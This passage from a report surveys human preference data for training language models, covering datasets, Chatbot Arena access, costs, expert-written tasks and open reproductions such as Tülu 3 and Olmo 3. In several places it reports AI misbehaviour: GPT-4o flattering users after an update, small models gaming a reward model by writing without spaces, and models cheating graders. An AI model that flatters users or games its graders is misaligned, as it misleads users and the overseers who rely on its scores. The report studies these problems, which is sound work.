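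Even old responses can be very useful for training a model on a narrow task. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, a much newer Llama model still learned to summarise from OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons. Before DPO, the model had been trained to imitate the preferred summaries, which would have made its writing more like the old responses and the comparisons more relevant. But this imitation also limits a model that could write better summaries, which may partly explain why small amounts of the same data made Qwen worse.

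### Four ways of sharing the cost

OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, who produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote the assistant's replies too, so the rankings compare answers written by people and are not on-policy for any model. The project has closed. Its data is still free to use, but nobody is adding judgements of newer models.

Chatbot Arena offers free access to AI models in return for votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023, and it has since become a company that, according to Contrary Research, collects preferences to help organisations judge how models perform in practice. The data it has published can help rank models, but much of it can't be used to train a reward model, which needs the text of the responses. Singh and colleagues used a public file of about 1.9 million votes that lists which models were compared and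 which won, but not the conversations. Another file includes the text, but for only 100,000 votes.

Research teams can pay a panel of people instead. PRISM (2024) recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 models and scored their answers. It recorded who made each choice, which most datasets don't, so researchers can study how preferences vary between groups. Community Alignment (2025), led by researchers at Meta, is much larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. With a panel, researchers can control who takes part, but they have to pay again to keep the data current.

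The remaining source is companies that publish data they have paid for. Anthropic released its dialogue comparisons, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference contains more than 40,000 human-judged examples. These datasets suit academic groups well, since the annotators followed written instructions and the licences are permissive. But companies decide what to release and when, and many vendor contracts forbid release by default.

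| Dataset | Who judged | Who bore the main cost | Size | Licence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | The volunteers | 161,443 messages | Apache 2.0 | Project closed |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | The site and model developers | 100,000 public votes with text, about 1.9 million without | Differs by release | Became a company |
| PRISM | Paid participants | Research funders | 8,011 conversations | Non-commercial for model responses | One-time collection |
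| Community Alignment | Paid annotators | Meta | Almost 200,000 comparisons | Open release | One-time collection so far |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | Crowdworkers | Anthropic | About 169,000 comparisons in the public release | MIT | Still available |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Paid annotators | NVIDIA | More than 40,000 examples | CC BY 4.0 | Latest in a series |

### Who gets the data from Chatbot Arena

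Companies can still benefit most from public votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2 percent. The 83 models with open weights together received 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open models 8.9 percent. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much as a group of academic and non-profit laboratories that included Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Ai2. That group's combined share works out to less than 1 percent.

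These estimates of access are based on how often each developer's models took part in votes. The researchers did not see what data the developers kept or used. Two developers can also receive the same prompt, because every vote involves two models.

Hosting makes the difference larger, because a developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20 percent of the prompts and votes involving that model. Even a smaller company can collect a lot of data by hosting its own model. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They analysed 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere had received in about six months. That is more than the number of comparisons in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, although a conversation without a vote is not a comparison.

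To estimate how much this access helps, the team trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on different amounts of Arena data. An AI judge compared their answers with those of a similarly sized Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
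| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. But the model learned by imitating conversations, so the experiment shows the value of training on text that resembles the test and doesn't show how useful the votes are.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes several of the claims. It objects that the 112 percent improvement (from 23.5 to 49.9) was measured on a fixed test with an AI judge and so shows nothing about results on the live site. The objection is fair against claims about the leaderboard, but it doesn't settle whether the data is useful for training.

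LMArena also says that open models account for 40.9 percent of the votes, not the 8.8 percent it attributes to the paper. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. The 8.8 percent covers only fully open models, and adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6 percent.

The company doesn't dispute the shares for OpenAI and Google, and the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps both numbers. LMArena explains that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is a sensible way to run a free service, but it sends the most data to developers that already have the strongest models. (The researchers' own stake matters here too: they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than commercial rivals.)

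### When human choices make a model worse

A university can download the 385,000 human preferences in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), but training on them could produce a worse model. The preferences are inferred from Reddit scores, without paying people or asking them which comment was more helpful. If two people comment on the same post and the later comment gets the higher score, it counts as preferred. The timing rule is sensible because an earlier comment has had longer to collect votes.

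In the fixed-budget study by Banerjee and colleagues, training on SHP lowered all three models' win rates. With HelpSteer3, win rates rose as the budget grew. Anthropic's data produced results between the two, even though the test prompts came from the same source as that dataset.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. A Reddit comment can score well because it is funny, or because many people happened to see it. The comments also don't read like answers from an assistant, and each model first learned to imitate them. Models trained on SHP varied most in the length of their answers, with an average of 244 tokens but a median of 81.

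The team tried to clean the data by keeping only forums about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, taking one pair from each post, and requiring the winning comment to have more than twice the losing comment's score. None of this closed the gap with the better datasets.

The experiment used at most 10,000 pairs, so it doesn't show the effect of using all 385,000. It also tested only one way of using them. Meta and Alibaba used forum preferences to train reward models, which don't learn to write like the comments. Forum data may still be useful for training reward models, but a university planning to use it for DPO should run a small test first.

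SHP also has no formal licence, and its creators say that the Reddit users own what they wrote. A university has a much clearer right to reuse and republish Anthropic's data, which has an MIT licence, or HelpSteer3, which is under CC BY 4.0.

### What would keep an open supply going

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that human feedback should be a growing public resource, because one-time collections don't keep up with changes in people and models. Their browser extension, ShareLM, records conversations on several chat websites, and contributors can pause the recording or delete a conversation. *The future of open human feedback* (2024), by Don-Yehiya and a larger group, proposes that people give feedback to specialised models they use themselves. They would have an incentive to contribute because their feedback would improve those models as well as go into a shared pool.

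That incentive is attractive because altruism alone will persuade only so many people to contribute. ShareLM still had few users when Don-Yehiya and colleagues described it. Ten people who tried it rated its installation 4.8 out of 5, but rated how often they used open models at only 2.7. If people mostly use commercial products, an open project has to collect data from those products or give people a reason to switch.

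Collecting conversations from other companies' products is fragile. An earlier extension, ShareGPT, gathered over 400,000 ChatGPT conversations but published only 90,000 before its data service shut down. ShareLM works by finding particular elements on a web page, so a redesign of the page could break it, and someone has to maintain it.

Donated ratings also need a different training method, because a thumbs-up shows that a person liked one answer without comparing it with another. Lambert notes that Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train on such ratings, but DPO and an ordinary reward model need pairs of answers to compare.

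Public money has since paid for actual pairs. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. Visitors compare two anonymous models without creating an account or being paid. By February 2026 they had cast more than 250,000 votes, and about 89 percent of the prompts were in French. Pix, a national platform for digital skills, includes the arena in its lessons on AI and expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026.

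The July 2026 release contains about 208,000 reactions, but fewer are usable. After removing ties and votes in other languages, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) had 137,293 French votes with a clear winner. Commissioning that many comparisons at $1.30 each would cost about $178,000. The government got the votes for free, but the service now pays for the computing to run the models, which companies including Google and Microsoft donated at first.

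Licences reduce the total again. The French state publishes the votes under an open licence, but it doesn't allow anyone to train on responses from proprietary models and some open-weight ones. In February 2026 the arena offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. If it paired them at random, about 52 percent of the pairs would contain no proprietary model:

(75 / 104) × (74 / 103) ≈ 0.52

The true share could be lower, since some of the other 75 models also have restrictions. A project that wants data for training could offer only models whose licences allow that use, but visitors come partly to try famous models.

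Protecting privacy also means losing some data. The French filter removes a whole conversation if it finds personal details anywhere in it, which happens about 5 percent of the time. Questions about health or family are probably removed more often than questions about grammar. ShareLM waits 24 hours before uploading conversations so that people can change their minds. The delay matters because once a conversation is public, others may keep copies even if its author later deletes it.

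Letting people vote without an account protects their privacy but makes spam harder to catch. If a fraction s of the votes are random clicks, the noise argument from earlier gives:

votes needed / votes needed without spam ≈ 1 / (1 − s)²

If 10 percent of votes are random clicks, a project needs about 1.2 times as many votes, and if 30 percent are, it needs twice as many. A project that doesn't pay for votes can afford this. An organised campaign for one company's style of answer is worse because it biases the results, and more votes reduce that bias only if they shrink the campaign's share of the total. Requiring accounts would help detect such campaigns and let researchers study how preferences differ between people, but some visitors would leave.

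Even a clean and well-funded arena yields few comparisons for on-policy training, because it pairs different models to show visitors which is better. If the French data were spread evenly over the 116 models with at least 100 votes, each would have about 2,400 comparisons, nearly all against another model. A public arena could sometimes show two answers from the same open model instead. Universities that started from that model could then share on-policy comparisons, but those votes would not count toward the leaderboard, which attracts many of the visitors.

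## What human data companies buy and gather now

AI companies now pay experts to write problems, marking schemes and simulated workplaces, and they collect choices from their own users as a by-product of running a chatbot. A university with a good shared supply of comparisons would still lack much of this data. Ordinary comparisons are no longer the main shortage in mathematics and coding, but developers have no automatic check that could replace them for tone, judgement and contested values.

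### From choosing answers to writing tests

OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT used people to write example answers and to rank responses for the reward model. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation between two researchers who had worked together at Ai2, Lambert says that openly documented recipes have moved away from both. He guesses that developers still use some human preference data but that synthetic data plays a much bigger part. He says reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Timbers adds that most leading developers have dropped DPO and incorporate preferences through the reward instead. They base much of this on technical reports from developers such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so their account is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

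The people companies still pay are increasingly specialists. Fortune (2024) already treated human ranking and expert labelling as separate causes of rising costs, and reported that some companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists. Fast Company Middle East reports that experts now write sample problems, solutions and grading rubrics.

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. A lawyer might write a prompt asking for a letter to end a tenancy, then specify that the letter must give the correct notice period, cite a valid ground and avoid threats. A language model can mark any number of answers against that list, whereas a comparison records a choice between only two answers.

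Companies also buy environments, which are simulated settings where a model can act. Barber and Denain describe them in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, drawing on interviews and written answers from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model gets a task, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a program called a grader compares the result with a reference solution.

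| What a company buys | What people produce | What scores the model | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A choice between two responses | A reward model trained on many choices | 10 cents to $20 |
| Task | An instruction and a grader | A test program, or a language model with a rubric | Mostly $200 to $2,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | A simulated site for tasks | Each task's grader | About $20,000 |
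| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | A more faithful simulation | Each task's grader | About $300,000 |

At those prices, $50,000 buys between 25 and 250 tasks. A task provides more feedback than a comparison, because the model can attempt it many times and the grader scores every attempt. Barber and Denain quote an estimate from Mechanize, an environment company, that the computing for these attempts costs about $2,400 per task. A thousand tasks at $1,000 each would then cost $1 million to buy and another $2.4 million in computing.

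Tasks go out of date too. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, the chance of at least one success is 73 percent in 64 attempts and 92 percent in 128. One interviewee said they might discard a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. Old tasks could suit a university better than old comparisons, since a task that has become too easy for a company's model may still be hard for a smaller one.

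Writing a grader that a model can't cheat takes repeated testing. In a coding task, for example, a model may look up the fix in a later version of the same code. Interviewees consistently said that resistance to such cheating was the most important mark of quality. One founder said finding experts was easier than managing them, and a researcher worried about contractors handing in a language model's work as their own.

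### Where automatic checks stop helping

Verifiable rewards reduce the need for human comparisons wherever someone can define success in advance, as in maths and much of coding. A program checks each attempt, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely, so nobody has to judge which of two attempts is better.

Even in coding, tests check only part of what people want. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some have better engineering trade-offs. Those trade-offs matter to a user who has to maintain the code.

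Tone is harder to specify. A rubric for a condolence letter can require the dead person's name and forbid clichés, but a letter can meet both conditions and still sound cold, so someone has to read it and react. An AI judge can imitate that reaction, but AI feedback can be biased.

When people disagree about values, a rubric can make scoring consistent, but it doesn't settle what to score. If a user asks whether assisted dying is wrong, one rubric writer might reward an answer that gives the best arguments on each side, while another might reward one that states the law and asks whether the user is safe. A model can learn to satisfy either rubric. Comparisons from a broad group of people don't settle the question either, but they show how opinion divides if the dataset records who made each choice.

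This division of labour fits Lambert's view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are still essential for establishing correct answers and guiding training, though much of that work no longer involves choosing between two responses.

### How much companies spend

Published totals don't separate preference data from other human work. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, reports that there are no good statistics, but that investors and insiders roughly estimate spending at more than $10 billion for 2025. About five companies accounted for the vast majority of it. If 1 percent of that money went on comparisons at $5 each, it would buy 20 million, or 14 times Meta's total for Llama 2. Comparisons could therefore have become a much smaller share of spending even as companies bought more of them.

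Better figures exist for Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test models. The Information, citing financial documents, reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. Makers of general-purpose models supplied about 91 percent of the 2026 revenue. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, states that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which would be roughly $410 million in those six months.

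In November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), a statement by Mercor's chief executive, describes evaluations, post-training and practice environments but never mentions comparisons. The statement promotes the company, so it is better evidence of where Mercor expects growth than of what its contractors currently do. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) describes vendors contracting lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. Some of that grading may well produce preference data.

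Investors are also backing companies that sell only environments. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reports a $750 million valuation for Fleet, a two-year-old startup. But in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, Palazzolo writes that AI developers have at times cut their spending on labelling, and that Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, missed its revenue and profit targets one year.

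The laboratories' own budgets are less clear. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but nobody has published what it actually spent. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* reports a forecast that OpenAI would spend $500 million on acquiring training data "this year" and less later. Which year this means is unclear, and the category could include licences for published text. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. If the $500 million is for the same year, it is less than 2 percent of that.

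### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang reach the opposite result in the best-known comparison of the two costs, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They added up the estimated revenue of vendors including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They then divided the total by the reported cost of training models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2.

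The two totals cover different things. Vendor revenue includes every customer and product, so it counts labels for models that are not on the list, data that a buyer threw away, and the vendor's profit. The computing total covers only final training runs, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of building data centres and the research that comes before a final run. If less than about a third of the vendors' revenue paid for data used in the listed models, computing would be the larger cost even when only final runs are counted. But vendor revenue also leaves out annotators whom AI companies employ directly, which makes the data total too low.

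Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the labelling increase largely to Mercor, whose annual revenue had reportedly grown from $1 million to $100 million. But Scale took in about $870 million in 2024, so Mercor was too small to multiply the whole market's total by 88. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' growth rates. Zhu and Kang do not expect such rates to continue.

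They also compare the cost of computing with the estimated cost of human labels for two models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 each, human labels for those examples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 to label at the same price.

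Both results depend on the estimated price of $100 per example. Data and computing would cost the same at $3.57 per example for MiniMax and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Zhu and Kang note that data would still cost more if their price were ten times too high. That is a fair reply for specialist work, but a developer that takes problems from public collections, or has another model write the answers, pays far less. The examples also have checkable answers, so neither case shows that *preference* data costs more than computing.

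Figures for 2025 make computing look larger relative to human data. Barber and Denain estimate OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. That implies about $9.5 billion in 2025, nearly as much as The Verge's estimate for the whole industry's spending on human data. The OpenAI figure includes experiments as well as final runs, which is probably why computing looks larger here. Barber and Denain conclude that spending on computing will still far exceed spending on environments.

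The narrower calculation can be more useful for a university. As the SkyRL-SQL example suggests, a group that briefly trains a free model on one skill could easily spend more on experts than on computing. A company developing a new general model is unlikely to do so.

### Choices and ratings from users

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, and often know the subject better than a hired annotator. OpenAI pays no annotation fee for these choices, and they are on-policy if both responses come from its current models.

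Little is public about how companies train on this feedback. The clearest account is OpenAI's 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explains why the company withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward had probably weakened the one that limited flattery. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

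Users can also choose carelessly, since nobody pays or trains them. Cai and Li propose showing responses from two different models, one of them known to be better, and checking how often each user picks the better model:

P(user picks the better model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the better model, and η is the user's level of attention, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 70 percent, a user who clicks at random picks the better model 50 percent of the time.

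Telling those users apart takes many choices from each user. If a company kept only people who picked the better model at least 14 times out of 20, about 6 percent of random clickers would pass and 39 percent of attentive users would fail. Cai and Li use a statistical model instead of a fixed cut-off, but it relies on the same noisy evidence. The method also assumes that attentive people share the same average preference between the models, so a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive.

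A university can copy the method but can't match the number of users. Suppose a research chatbot has 1,000 users who each hold five conversations a week. If it shows a pair of responses in 2 percent of conversations and half the users answer, it collects 50 comparisons a week. A product with 100 million users who behaved the same way would collect five million. Companies also have good reason not to share these conversations, which contain private information and commercially useful data. Public voting sites provide a substitute, but their visitors come to test models and may ask different questions from people trying to get work done.

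Companies with popular products can collect more than votes from their users. Barber and Denain note that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can use data from their users to build training tasks. A university can ask programmers to invent realistic tasks, but Cursor can see what users actually request and where its model fails.

### How the gap has changed

The gap between academic groups and industry has narrowed for ordinary comparisons, because an academic group can download old ones or pay about a cent to have an AI model judge each new one. The gap has probably widened for expert tasks, where computing may cost more than the tasks, and for user feedback, which a university can't buy.

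Maths is a partial exception. Barber and Denain report that maths tasks are relatively easy to produce, since many need only a question and a checkable answer. But one founder found that they don't improve other abilities much, so a university that relied on them would still be short of data for everyday office work.

Academic groups may be less far behind industry on tone and contested values than one would expect from the gap in spending. A university with a few hundred paid participants can ask each of them for reasons, record their backgrounds and return to them later, while a company can collect millions of clicks without learning why people made them. The smaller study can answer questions about human preferences that a larger number of votes can't, though it won't produce a better commercial chatbot.

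## Which alignment training has been reproduced outside companies

Groups outside the big AI companies have repeated most stages of post-training, but nearly always with existing human comparisons or comparisons made by an AI model. Whether this counts as reproducing RLHF depends on the definition. There are good examples of reruns, which apply a published method to the data released with it, and of matches, which reach similar scores in a different way. Nobody has published a full repetition, with new annotators, instructions and comparisons, for a general assistant.

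### Rerunning OpenAI's summary experiment

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. The team came from Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models), the Montreal research institute Mila and a laboratory at the Chinese company NetEase, so even this rerun was only partly academic. They taught open models of three sizes to imitate human summaries, trained reward models on OpenAI's released comparisons, and ran PPO for a million attempted summaries, as OpenAI had. They trained every model four times with different random seeds.

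The rerun reproduced the main finding that larger models write better summaries. Its best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, beat the human-written summary nearly 80 percent of the time. But GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, whereas OpenAI had used people, so the rerun didn't retest whether people prefer the results. The data also differed slightly, since the public training set contains 92,858 comparisons, more than OpenAI's paper reports.

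The smallest models, with one billion parameters, sometimes failed. Two of them received high scores from the reward model, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. One of the two had learned to write without spaces between words.

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that a team has to get right, some of which they had to infer. For example, the reward model learns to score a summary only at the marker that ends it, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless. They concluded from OpenAI's behaviour and code that unfinished summaries probably got a fixed score of −1. They also guessed that OpenAI had reused posts, because a million attempts is about 8.6 times the number of posts in the training set.

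If the rerun had failed, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the original claim was false or the published account had left out a detail. It succeeded partly because OpenAI had released its code, a trained model and its comparisons. Companies rarely release all three for a current assistant.

### Tülu 3: similar scores without buying human data

Ai2's *Tülu 3* is the best-known match for companies' alignment training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, which had learned to predict text but had no post-training. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 22 and had each write a response. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one.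 For some prompts, one of the responses came from an earlier version of Tülu 3, which made that part of the data on-policy.

This produced 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team ran DPO on these pairs, then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table compares the larger model with company models of the time. Its last row is an average calculated from the published scores.

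| Test | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 75.3 |
| Safety | 88.3 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 91.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 49.8 | 33.4 | 49.7 | 47.3 |
| Average of the other ten | 77.7 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 76.5 |

Tülu's lead over Meta's chat model comes entirely from safety and AlpacaEval. Companies use human comparisons to improve similar qualities, so the result challenges the idea that only purchased human data will work. But an AI model judges AlpacaEval, and it may favour the same kinds of responses as the AI model that labelled Tülu's training data. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were their developers' small models, and the Tülu team had to estimate a few of these two models' scores statistically.

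The choice of judge had little effect on benchmark scores. In a test on 10,000 prompts, pairs labelled by GPT-4o led to an average score of 57.3, compared with 57.2 for pairs labelled by the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert and colleagues could therefore have done this without using OpenAI's judge, though they would still have relied on company-trained models.

Training the final models was cheap. DPO for the 8-billion-parameter version took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs, which would cost $160 at $2 per GPU-hour. But Lambert estimates in Interconnects that the whole project cost more than $1 million. The cost of the final runs excludes staff, failed experiments and data generation. In the same post, he estimates that post-training cost $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2 and over $50 million for Llama 3.1, on which about 200 people worked.

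Lambert helped lead Tülu 3, so his estimate for it is better informed than his estimates for Meta. The 50-fold difference overstates how much cheaper the academic route is, because it excludes what Meta paid to develop the base model and what OpenAI paid to develop the judge.

Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes a larger, 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. Ai2 reports that it matched or beat DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o on many benchmarks. Training used 256 GPUs at once, and one round of reinforcement learning took about 35 minutes, which would cost roughly $300 at $2 per GPU-hour. Ai2 could test few settings at that price, and it ended training when it ran out of computing, although the maths score was still rising.

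### Olmo 3: preference pairs without a judge

Ai2's next project also stopped relying on Meta's base model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from scratch and released the data, code and intermediate versions.

The team built preference pairs without a judge for the version of Olmo that reasons before answering. For each of 200,000 prompts, it took one response from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from the same developer, and always counted the larger model's response as better. This method, called delta learning, assumes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it has little to learn from either. Olmo got worse when the team trained it to imitate Qwen3-32B's responses, but pairing the same kind of response with a worse one gave a useful signal.

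In the 7-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the AlpacaEval score from 43.9 to 50.6 and the score on a coding test from 67.8 to 75.1, but lowered the score on one maths test from 94.4 to 92.4. Ettinger and colleagues present the stage mainly as a way to make the model more capable. The stage uses the same algorithm as ordinary preference training, but no person or AI model compared the two responses, so it can't show what people want.

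Because Ai2 published the method, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) could retest it with different pairs of models writing the responses. Averaged over those pairs, the change in overall benchmark score ranged from −0.14 to +0.82 percentage points. The method's effect may therefore depend heavily on which models write the responses, or on which model learns from them.

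The computing for the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would have cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Training used 1,024 GPUs for 56 days, with about 47 days spent on learning to predict text and nine on post-training. This estimate excludes staff and the earlier research on smaller models. The paper lists 30 core contributors, whose time would cost $6 million for a year at an assumed $200,000 each.

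### Apertus: a publicly funded model

Two public Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used text from 1,811 languages and up to 4,096 GPUs, and released the models with the code and scripts to rebuild the training data.

The Apertus team relied heavily on other groups' prompts and models for its preference training. The prompts came mostly from Ai2's previous model, Olmo 2. Five Llama and Qwen models and Apertus itself generated responses. For about 381,000 ordinary prompts, Skywork AI's reward model scored the responses. The team then chose one response that scored higher than all ten of Apertus's own and another that scored lower than most of them.

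The team used a separate process for about 73,000 prompts on contested subjects. It wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 articles on matters such as preventing harm and handling conflicts between values. It surveyed Swiss residents to check the Charter, but an AI judge, rather than people, then assessed responses against it.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also removed data with restrictive licences. When they tested this on the examples used for imitation, the average score on multilingual benchmarks fell from 0.511 to 0.489. A company willing to take more legal risk could avoid that loss by keeping the data.

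Ettinger and colleagues tested Apertus alongside their own models and Alibaba's Qwen 3:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Olmo 2 Instruct 32B | Apertus Instruct 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 96.2 | 95.4 | 49.2 | 36.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 36.4 | 27.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 36.4 | 26.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 69.1 | 75.6 | 38.0 | 19.9 |

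Olmo 3.1 came close to Qwen 3, a company model of the same size. The comparison didn't include any company's largest model. Apertus scored much lower, but it doesn't reason at length before answering, so it is fairer to compare it with Olmo 2. Apertus's base model was also weaker at maths and coding than Olmo 3's, so the scores in this table don't show that its preference training failed.

### Why there is no full repetition

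*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders couldn't check a full reproduction that a group had done privately.

The closest examples to industry RLHF outside companies, AlpacaFarm's check of its simulated annotators and Ai2's MultiPref dataset, are small. Neither repeated the cycle of having people judge a model, retraining it, and having people judge the new version. Meta, by comparison, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

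Most groups also have little reason to attempt a full replication, which would cost more than using AI labels and might not raise benchmark scores. It would be useful for showing how the human part of RLHF works, but that is hard to justify to a funder who wants a better model.

### What four budgets could buy

The budgets below are illustrations. They assume $2 per GPU-hour and, unless stated otherwise, $1.30 per human comparison.

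| Who | Budget | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Student | $1,000 | Rerun DPO 12 times on released pairs |
| University group | $50,000 | Collect 10,000 comparisons, train small models and have people evaluate them |
| Well-funded nonprofit | $1.5 million or more | Repeat something like Tülu 3 and add 100,000 human comparisons |
| Public consortium | $10 million or more | Train a large model from scratch and align it with public input |

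The student relies on Ai2's releases to stay within budget. *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of a variant of DPO, used about 209,000 of the Olmo 3 preference pairs to train a seven-billion-parameter model. Each run took about 40 GPU-hours and cost about $80. The student could change the algorithm or select different pairs, but could afford very few new human judgements.

A university group could carry out one round of a full replication on a small model for $44,800. The comparisons would cost $13,000, ten weeks of a researcher's time would cost $20,000, fifty training runs would cost $4,000, and a final evaluation with 6,000 human judgements would cost $7,800. If each human judgement cost $5 instead of $1.30, the total would be $104,000.

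The nonprofit's budget consists of Lambert's $1 million estimate for Tülu 3 plus $500,000 for 100,000 comparisons at $5 each. That would pay for several rounds of collection, and the nonprofit would publish the annotators' instructions with the data. An organisation that also wanted to train its own base model would need several million dollars more, judging by Olmo 3.

The consortium's main cost would be computing. Apertus's larger model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 4.7 million GPU-hours and cost $9.3 million, based on the speed Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo, adjusted for model size. This estimate is rough because the Swiss machine is different. Buying 100,000 human comparisons for $500,000 would add only about 5 percent. A public body could also ask volunteers for comparisons, as the French government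 does with its arena, and choose participants who represent the country.

### What outsiders can't check with old data

A university can't learn from released comparisons how different annotators would have changed a model. Anthropic's dialogue data, for example, reflects only the choices of the workers it hired and the instructions they followed.

Apertus's developers collected 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities to identify ideologically controversial prompts. Any two volunteers agreed 66 percent of the time, and all of them agreed on 52 percent of the prompts. A panel from outside the universities might have labeled different prompts as controversial, which would have changed the set of prompts that came under the Charter.

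Instructions to annotators raise the same problem. Suppose a company tells annotators to prefer the more complete answer when both are correct. If its model later gives long answers, outsiders can't tell whether the instruction, the annotators' own taste or the training algorithm was responsible. They could test two sets of instructions on an AI judge, but people might respond differently.

Independent researchers have even less material for checking a company's explanation of its own product. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, because OpenAI hasn't published the model or the user ratings used in the update.

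### What small controlled studies can answer

Researchers don't always need a company's data to find out how a problem can arise. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Columbia used Olmo 3 to study why models give in when a user says a correct answer is wrong. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways.

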